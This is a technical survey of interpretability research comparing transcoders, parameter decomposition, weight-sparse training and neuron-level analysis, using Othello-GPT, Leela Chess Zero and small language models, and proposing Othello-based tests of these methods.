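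The decision trees did well in the first layer but much worse in later layers. The table gives the percentage of features whose best tree reached each F1 score.

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder, above 0.99 | 58.1 | 16.7 | 10.4 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Transcoder, above 0.90 | 84.9 | 75.7 | 67.5 | 48.7 | 57.6 | 70.8 |
| Autoencoder, above 0.99 | 35.8 | 28.2 | 20.7 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 6.8 |

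The decline depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.90, the last layer looks better than the middle ones, though Zhang notes that many of its trees are too deep for a person to understand. The lower threshold is also easier to reach than it sounds. Zhang fitted the trees on samples with equal numbers of active and inactive cases. If the scores also come from such samples, then for a feature active in 5% of real positions, a tree with 90% precision and 90% recall would be right only about a third of the time when it predicts that the feature is active.

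Zhang then tried stronger classifiers. Single trees scored above 0.90 for about 70% of features. Forests of 100 trees reached that score for another 13.3% of the transcoder features and 7.7% of the autoencoder features, leaving 13.1% and 20.0% that neither method could predict that well. Zhang concludes that the roughly 700 facts available to the trees lack the right descriptors for these remaining features, and that adding descriptors would help more than a stronger classifier. That is plausible for features that compute flips, but some features may have no short description at all, and the forests' failure doesn't show whether a feature lacks a short description or the trees only lacked the right descriptors.

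The near-perfect accuracy also doesn't show that a transcoder computes the same thing as the layer it replaces. Zhang trained the dictionaries to preserve the network's move predictions, with a penalty on the number of active features, and not to reproduce the MLP's output. A transcoder's output can therefore differ from the MLP's, as long as later layers still produce the same move predictions.

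Zhang also compares these scores with those of Singh and colleagues, who fitted decision trees to raw neurons and reached an $R^2$ of about 0.8. Zhang attributes the difference between 0.8 and 0.99 mostly to neurons that serve several purposes. But the 0.99 is an F1 score, which measures whether a tree predicts *when* a feature is active, while $R^2$ measures how well it predicts *how* active. Suppose a feature is on in 10% of positions, with activations spread evenly between 0 and 10. A tree that identifies exactly when the feature is on, and predicts its average active value of 5 each time, has an F1 score of 1 but an $R^2$ of only 0.73. Zhang's own features can also vary widely while active. The activation of one endgame detector, which has an F1 score of 0.96, rises from 0.9 to 11.0 within a few moves. The two studies also differ in the board, the trees and the facts available to the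 trees, so their results don't show that sparse features are easier to explain than neurons.

Interventions show that some features affect predictions. Zhang swapped the activations of two layer-0 features, one indicating that the latest move was on square 32 and the other that it was on square 18. The probability of moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and that of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In layer 4, switching off nine features for an opposing disc on one square raised the probability of a move that the disc had made illegal from 0.02% to 7.37%. All six experiments used a single game. Zhang calls a complete circuit trace "currently impossible" because it would need interpretable features at every layer.

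### A chess network that is given the board

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin et al., 2026) replaces both the MLPs and the attention layers of Leela Chess Zero. It replaces the attention heads with thousands of tiny trained ones, only a few of which are active at once. Each tiny head copies a single number from other squares.

Leela receives the position directly, as 64 tokens for the 64 squares, so this work can show how a network uses a world state but not how it infers one from moves. Leela's interpreters also have an advantage over Othello-GPT's, because every activation already belongs to a particular square. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature or neuron responded to one thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, the attention features 3.73 and raw neurons 2.05.

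In the main case study, White can checkmate immediately by moving the queen to h7, supported by a bishop on d3. Leela gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture. Three attention features carry information about the bishop's control from d3 to h7. When the researchers cut that connection, the checkmate's probability fell to 23.4%. Another feature marks the squares that a black rook defends. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, as if the rook guarded that square, the checkmate's probability fell to 9.3%.

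They also tried to explain why Leela doesn't give the checkmate a higher probability. Removing White's pawn on g2 raised that probability to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. The close match is good evidence that the feature represents the pawn. There is less support for their explanation that the pawn makes Leela overrate defense. That explanation relies partly on a feature for exchanging queens, and suppressing that feature at double strength raised the checkmate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points.

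The links between features come from such interventions in a given position, so the resulting pathway is specific to that position, not a set of fixed weights. The 100 most influential features for each of Leela's two top-rated moves overlap by only 7% on average, which suggests that much of a trace would have to be redone for each move.

### What a substitute can explain

A transcoder's weights are separate from the network's. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a trace through a substitute explains the substitute, and explains the original only if the substitute is faithful to it. The virtual weight between two transcoder features is exact, but the original network may have no corresponding number.

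A transcoder can match an MLP's outputs without being faithful to its mechanism. Suppose the MLP responds to fact A, and fact B holds in the same training games. A transcoder that responds to B gives the same outputs in those games, but fails in the first game where only one of the facts holds. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), which attributes this concern to Chris Olah, describes one remedy, Jacobian matching. This adds a penalty when the transcoder's output responds differently from the MLP's to small changes in the input. In the example, it could expose the error, because changing A would affect only the MLP's output.

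Another reply is to correct the substitute's errors. Barez and colleagues describe a version that replaces all of a language model's MLP layers with transcoders, keeps the attention patterns and normalisation from one prompt, and adds back whatever the transcoders missed. These corrections guarantee that it reproduces the original's activations on that prompt exactly, however poor the features are. With the transcoders' uncorrected output, the top prediction matches the original's on only about half of prompts.

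Researchers can also test features in the original network, as the Leela study does by changing that network's residual stream. If the predictions change as expected, the feature's direction matters to the network itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that this only reduces the problem, since the features still come from the transcoder. Even when an edit succeeds, the original network may not compute that direction the way the transcoder does.

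The most direct evidence on this last point comes from *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), which examined 13 transcoders for language models and found that many features are nearly copies of single neurons, reading and writing almost the same directions. In late layers, these "neuron features" account for about half of all feature activity. They are also the features that match the MLP's response to small changes. Features that change with the transcoder's random start are poor candidates for parts of the original mechanism, and neuron features were much more stable than the others. In one transcoder with about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a close match in a second transcoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 9% of the others.

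They also kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the rest. This preserved the models' predictions better than transcoders did, although it reproduced the layer's output less well. Transcoders were far better at isolating specific concepts such as two-word phrases. The chosen feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the chosen neuron did so in almost none. So the additional features can be useful labels for what a layer responds to without being part of how it computes. The result may not carry over to Othello-GPT, which has a different kind of neuron, but anyone tracing the board through a transcoder could run the same checks. The alternative is to split the original weight matrices into simpler pieces instead of replacing the layer.

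## Breaking the weights themselves into parts

Parameter decomposition splits a network's original weight matrices into simpler pieces that add up to them, which avoids the doubts about substitutes such as transcoders. Researchers can also train a network with so few connections that people can read its weights directly. Both approaches have been tried since 2025, almost entirely on language models and toy problems.

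### A matrix as a sum of pieces

The simplest piece of a matrix has the form $uv^\top$ and is called a rank-one matrix. Applied to an input *x*, it gives $(v\cdot x)\,u$, so it reads one direction and writes another, like a neuron without the nonlinearity. A weight matrix is a sum of such subcomponents:

$$W=\sum_{c}u_c v_c^\top .$$

There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix like this. Suppose the input (1, 0) means that the latest move was on C2, (0, 1) means that it was on C3, and the matrix passes both on unchanged. Here are two possible splits:

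$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each move needs only one piece under the first split, but both pieces under the second. Parameter decomposition is a search for splits like the first, in which every input needs as few pieces as possible. Which split achieves this depends on the inputs that occur, so finding the pieces takes data as well as the weights they come from. There can also be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for overlapping features.

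To make "needs" precise, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, define a subcomponent's causal importance on an input as a number $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. At 0, one can remove the subcomponent completely or partly without changing the network's output. At 1, it has to stay whole. In general, one may multiply it by any number between $g_c(x)$ and 1:

$$W'(x,r)=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad 0\le r_c\le 1 .$$

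The output should stay nearly the same for every choice of the numbers $r_c$. This test is much stricter than only checking the output with all the unimportant pieces removed at once. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

The strict version also makes it hard to invent pieces. Suppose a decomposition replaced the piece for C2 with ten near-copies, each for a different stage of the game, and counted only one as important at a time. That copy would have to produce the original piece's full effect by itself. The output would also have to stay the same when the other nine were switched back on, but it would then be far too large.

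### From attributions to an adversary

The first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each component was a full set of weights for the whole network, so a hundred components needed a hundred times the network's memory. APD used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, and kept the top *k*. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out that gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component. The right *k* is also usually unknown in advance, and APD found the correct mechanisms in toy networks only for a narrow range of settings.

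SPD, the stochastic version of APD, uses rank-one subcomponents within single matrices, which take far less memory than APD's components. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance from $v_c\cdot x$, which removes the need to choose *k*. Training draws the numbers $r_c$ at random and penalises changes in the output. SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the APD paper, and in two harder ones that APD couldn't handle. It still splits a mechanism that spans several directions or layers into separate subcomponents, which someone has to group afterwards.

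Random removal is a weak test when there are many pieces. Suppose 1,000 unimportant subcomponents each shift a logit by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Removing random fractions of them typically shifts the logit by about 0.09, because most of the effects cancel. Removing exactly the 500 that push upwards shifts it by 5. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, which uses gradient ascent to find the values of $r_c$ that do the most damage. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

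| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an adversary removes unimportant subcomponents |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when chance removes them |
| Importance | The total of $\lvert g_c\rvert^p$ over all subcomponents and positions |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important at many positions |
| Remainder | The difference between the matrix and the sum of its subcomponents |

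The method keeps the remainder as an extra piece, so the pieces always add up exactly to the original weights. The importance of this extra piece is defined as zero, so the network also has to work without it.

Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes share one rank-one matrix, and the frequency term discourages this. For a subcomponent that is important at *n* positions, the penalty is roughly $n\log_2(1+n)$. Two subcomponents used at 100 positions each then have a total penalty of 1,332, while a merged one used at all 200 has a penalty of 1,530, so the term favors splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merging in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when $v_c\cdot x$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They aren't confident that this penalty or the other terms are the best choices.

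### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The main test of VPD used a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were in use. On average, 205 of those were important at any one position. The table gives the model's loss on new text with different sets of subcomponents kept and the remainder removed. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

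| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Share of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All | 2.72 | 82.4 |
| Unimportant ones removed by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8 |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0 |

This is a good result for a decomposition of a whole model, but the fourth row means that the important subcomponents alone perform only as well as the model did after about an eighth of its training. What the model learned after that point depends at least partly on subcomponents that the method classifies as unimportant.

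The adversary can also still find removals that greatly change the output if it searches for long enough. The KL divergence from the original output, which is 0 for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to 160 steps or more, though they don't think complete robustness would necessarily be desirable.

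VPD had mixed results against transcoders. With the usual training objectives, it preserved the model's predictions better for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when all methods trained on the same objectives, but the transcoders then did worse when the test differed from the training. VPD's clearest strength is that it doesn't use more subcomponents just because more are available. With up to eight times as many available, it still used 6,500–7,000 (by a somewhat different count), whereas larger transcoders used more features.

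It also works on attention layers. Splitting the query and key matrices turns the attention score of head *h* into a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

$$x_t^\top W^h_{QK}\,x_s=\sum_{c,c'}\big(v_{Q,c}\cdot x_t\big)\,\big(u^h_{Q,c}\cdot u^h_{K,c'}\big)\,\big(v_{K,c'}\cdot x_s\big).$$

(This model also rotates the *u* vectors by an angle that depends on the distance between the positions.) Layer 1 uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents. One pair makes several heads attend to the most recent tokens. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent had little effect. Researchers who looked at heads one at a time had found a "previous token head" in many models. Here the behaviour is spread across the layer, though one head shows it most strongly. The same could be true of Othello-GPT's odd and even heads, which each cover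 part of the board.

Bushnaq and colleagues also traced how subcomponents interact when the model chooses a gendered pronoun or closes a bracket, and they edited by hand the weights that predict emoticons. Their traces follow the model's real weights more closely than a transcoder does. But each trace still covers only particular inputs, and a separate trained network predicts which subcomponents matter.

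### Pieces tied to features

VPD judges its pieces mainly by the network's final output, which is a distant signal for a matrix deep inside a large model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use a closer one. Their method, ASPD, trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream together with the pieces of a matrix, and pairs each piece with one feature. The piece is on exactly when its feature is active:

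$$\hat y_t=\sum_c \mathbf 1[a_c(t)>0]\,\big(v_c\cdot x_t\big)\,u_c .$$

Here $a_c(t)$ is the feature's activation, and $\hat y_t$ should match the matrix's actual output, $Wx_t$. Each piece therefore has a candidate meaning from the start.

In one test, a language model was given four passages on which one piece was active and a fifth from another piece, and had to pick out the fifth. For one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD's pieces and 20% with VPD's, which is the rate expected from guessing. VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens, with an overlap of 0.44 compared with 0.03 for ASPD's. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the original form of VPD didn't preserve the predictions of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models well enough to be included in the comparison of circuits. Both tests come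 from developers of rival methods and replace single matrices, which is not how VPD's own developers used it. But they suggest that VPD's success on a four-layer model won't carry over to larger ones without changes.

ASPD produces clearer pieces, but it doesn't require them to add up to the original matrix or test them with arbitrary removals. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai dropped both after finding that they had mixed or harmful effects. The pieces now only imitate the matrix's output on typical inputs, and Cao, Pruinelli and Thai show that a transcoder is a special case of their method. The earlier question about substitutes therefore applies here too, but it is less serious because ASPD imitates one linear map rather than a whole MLP.

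Yan and colleagues approximate a matrix by a product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$, without input-dependent gates. Each piece reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. This takes less than 1% of the data that transcoders need for the same accuracy. One version uses no data at all, but part of its limited accuracy then goes to inputs that never occur. For tracing a world state, a split that depends only on the weights would be attractive because its pieces could not be artifacts of the choice of games.

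### Training a network with few weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models in which most weights are zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries of each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Because each neuron has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

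The models learned to continue Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest set of connections that could still do the task with everything else fixed at its average. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Removing just the circuit from a model badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

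One circuit, with nine connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quote, and another has a positive activation for double quotes and a negative one for single quotes. A head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's output to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The circuit's main parts have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone who didn't know the task could plausibly have worked out what they do.

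A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head checks whether the result is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues saw that this should fail on long lists, because the same brackets make up a smaller share of the tokens. It did, in the full model as well as in the circuit, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. That is better evidence than another successful ablation, since the explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had looked for. (An Othello head that spreads its attention evenly over earlier moves has the same problem with dilution.)

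Training and running these sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, according to a figure that Yan and colleagues cite. Gao and colleagues say that their models are unlikely ever to match the best ones, and that they haven't managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a network larger while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and readability, but making it sparser at a fixed size improves readability and reduces ability.

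A sparse network may also solve a task differently from a dense one. For example, a sparse Othello network might track the board by a method that Othello-GPT doesn't use. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate activations between the two, but the results are preliminary.

### One description per weight

If a sparse network's weights are readable, we should be able to say what any one of them does without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to do this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, using weights sampled from the MLPs of four models. They removed a weight, found where in a text the predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs describing what those places have in common. For example, a program might check whether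 the previous token is a quotation mark and the current one is a word.

To score a program *f*, they removed the weight everywhere except where *f* applies, then everywhere except where it doesn't. With $L_0$ for the loss of the intact model and $\Delta L$ for the increase when the weight is missing everywhere,

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{L_f-L_0}{\Delta L},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{L_{\neg f}-L_0}{\Delta L}.$$

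Suppose the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Restoring the weight only where *f* applies lowers the loss to 2.002, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers it to 2.009. Recovery is then 0.8 and inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.8 here. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and *f* applies to at most half of all positions. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

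| Model | Text used to write the program | New text | Reliably, on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

According to the paper's summary, 12% of the surviving weights in sparse models have a short description that passes the strict test on new text, and 31% have one that passes the lenient test, so most have no short description that works under either test. However, the gap between sparse and dense models is large under the strict test, and about a quarter of the weights with the greatest effect on the loss pass it in the sparse models. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases, so one could have a correct description for every weight and still not know the algorithm.

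### Large weights that do nothing useful

Once researchers have readable parts, they still need to know which connections between them matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) shows how the obvious method, multiplying out the virtual weights and looking at the largest, can mislead.

The model has one layer and 2.9 million weights. In one training passage, it has to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make the model's predictions worse, so it can't be something the model learned to do.

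Interference exists because the model has 4,096 tokens but only 256 dimensions. If the tokens' directions were random, the best match among them for any given vector would have a cosine of more than 0.2 by chance. Training can't remove an unwanted match in isolation, because changing the vector for "IN" also changes its products with every other token. It can leave the match in place if other parts of the model outweigh its effect. So interference weights needn't be small, and a connection can be meaningless even when both of its ends are easy to interpret.

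Turner and colleagues measure two things for each virtual weight. Effectiveness is how much it changes the predictions, estimated as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where *a* lists what the weight adds to each logit and the variance uses the model's own probabilities *p*. For a weight that adds an amount *a* to one token with probability *p*, the variance is $p(1-p)a^2$. A weight of 3 towards a token with a probability of one in a million scores 0.0000045. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08, nearly 18,000 times as much. For "IN", the connection to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the best ones, and sorting by effectiveness moved the correct "E" up to second place.

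A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when we remove it, which is negative if the weight does harm. This is the quantity we want, but a single weight usually helps on some passages and hurts on others, so it takes an enormous amount of text to tell which effect is larger.

Replacing the MLP with a transcoder and multiplying out all the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs gave 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful. Raw size was a much poorer guide than effectiveness to which weights could be removed, though for some features, such as one for Chinese text, the largest weights were also the useful ones.

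There were still far too many weights left to read. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average, so even a perfect filter that kept every helpful weight would keep tens of millions. Giving up a tenth of the total benefit would cut the share kept to an estimated 2.4%, or about 8 million weights, which is still more than the original model has. Turner and colleagues conclude that the problem is the choice of parts, and that the same model might look sparse if it were described with better ones. They expect the parts that VPD finds to suffer from interference too.

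Effective weights can also mislead when read one at a time. One feature is active on newlines in lists of code declarations, but its direct connection from the newline token is weak, and its connections from other whitespace tokens are strongly negative. This is because attention supplies a positive signal for all of these tokens, and the direct connections cancel it for all except newlines. The feature's largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but an opposite signal through attention cancels nearly all of their effect.

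### Are ordinary neurons readable after all?

Transcoders and parameter decomposition both assume that a network's own neurons are the wrong parts to study. Cammarata had helped to popularise this view, citing an image model with neurons that responded to unrelated things, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it was a mistake. The essay attributes the earlier evidence to flaws in that model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret.

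Neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B can be strongly negative as well as positive, unlike Othello-GPT's, which never go much below zero. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. These estimates are preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron started out detecting "iy", then "diy", and later also "do it yourself", which could be considered one job that grew or two different jobs.

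The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports measurements on a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to repair 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The simulation result is more impressive, because telling a relevant passage from a random one is fairly easy.

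*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron writes as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the paper's samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. A fact usually depended on many neurons, but those neurons were related to it. In Part 2, neurons chosen by their descriptions steered models about as well as trained methods did, but they were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text.

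The number of neurons is a serious difficulty for this programme, because even if each neuron has a clear job, someone has to explain how they work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the 2.9% standard to 23 open models. At each token, larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The post also points out that Tigges and colleagues left their model's shared expert untouched. Counting it raises the share of neurons kept from under 8% to about 18%.

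*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports blunter criticism from two other critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, arguing that features overlap in the residual stream, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where overlap would cause too much noise. Part of the evidence is that VPD found fewer MLP subcomponents in use than there are neurons. The model has 12,288 neurons, more than all its live subcomponents together, including those in attention. The evidence would be more convincing if those subcomponents preserved more of the model's ability.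 Still, the position fits well with Turner and colleagues' result, because readable neurons would still exchange signals through a crowded residual stream, and many of the virtual weights between them would be accidents.

In Othello-GPT, nearly half the neurons in layer 5 each follow a short rule fairly closely, and neuron L1N1411 seems to flip discs along a single diagonal. But researchers have found rules for far fewer neurons in the layers that compute most of the board state.

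### What an Othello test would measure

No published study appears to have used parameter decomposition, weight-sparse training or the measures of interference on a network with a known world state like Othello's board. The closest case is Gao and colleagues' circuit for nested lists, which tracks a single number using an average that fails on long inputs. Othello-GPT is small enough for parameter decomposition. Its 48 attention and MLP matrices have about 25 million weights, slightly fewer than VPD has already split.

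Empty squares would be the first test, since the answer is known. For each of the 60 moves, layer 0's value matrix should have a subcomponent that reads that move, and the output matrix should have one that writes "not empty" for the same square. A program can list every position where someone played C3 and compare the list with the positions where the supposed C3 subcomponent is important. If a method fails this test, there is no reason to trust its results about flips.

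The odd heads would be a harder test. They perform one simple operation, reversing the label of every disc they copy, but a rank-one piece can reverse the label along only one direction, so reversing 20 squares independently takes about 20 pieces. Othello would show whether the decomposition's method for grouping pieces can then identify these as parts of the same operation.

For flips, one would compare the subcomponents of the MLP matrices with the 960 exact rules and with looser ones such as L1N421's. Each subcomponent reads a single direction, so the "and" in a rule has to come from the nonlinearity between a subcomponent that reads and one that writes. One would therefore have to examine them in pairs. If most subcomponents involved one neuron each, that would support Cammarata's view. If a subcomponent drew on dozens of neurons and matched an exact rule, that would explain why Maar's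 search for flipping neurons failed. If the subcomponents matched only rough local rules, the bag of heuristics would look more likely.

The decomposition should be tested on games made to be unusual, such as those with many flips in quick succession, as well as on ordinary games. The test would keep only the pieces marked as important and check whether the network still made the same predictions, including its mistakes. Probes should check the board separately, because VPD only requires its pieces to preserve the predictions, so they may lose information about a disc that never affects a legal move. Comparisons with raw neurons, transcoder features and a second decomposition from a different random start would show how much of the result comes from the network.

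Othello would be equally useful for studying interference, because we can work out which connections ought to matter, whereas nobody can list them for language. For example, the direct connection from the move C3 to the prediction C3 should be strongly negative, because nobody plays on a square twice, while a connection from C3 to "H7 is not empty" should not exist. One could therefore check whether effectiveness and helpfulness pick out the right virtual weights, and train a sparse Othello network to see how many of its weights can be described in terms of the board. The programs that describe these weights could refer to "D3 is mine" directly, which would be a fairer test than requiring them to recognise a board position from a list of moves.
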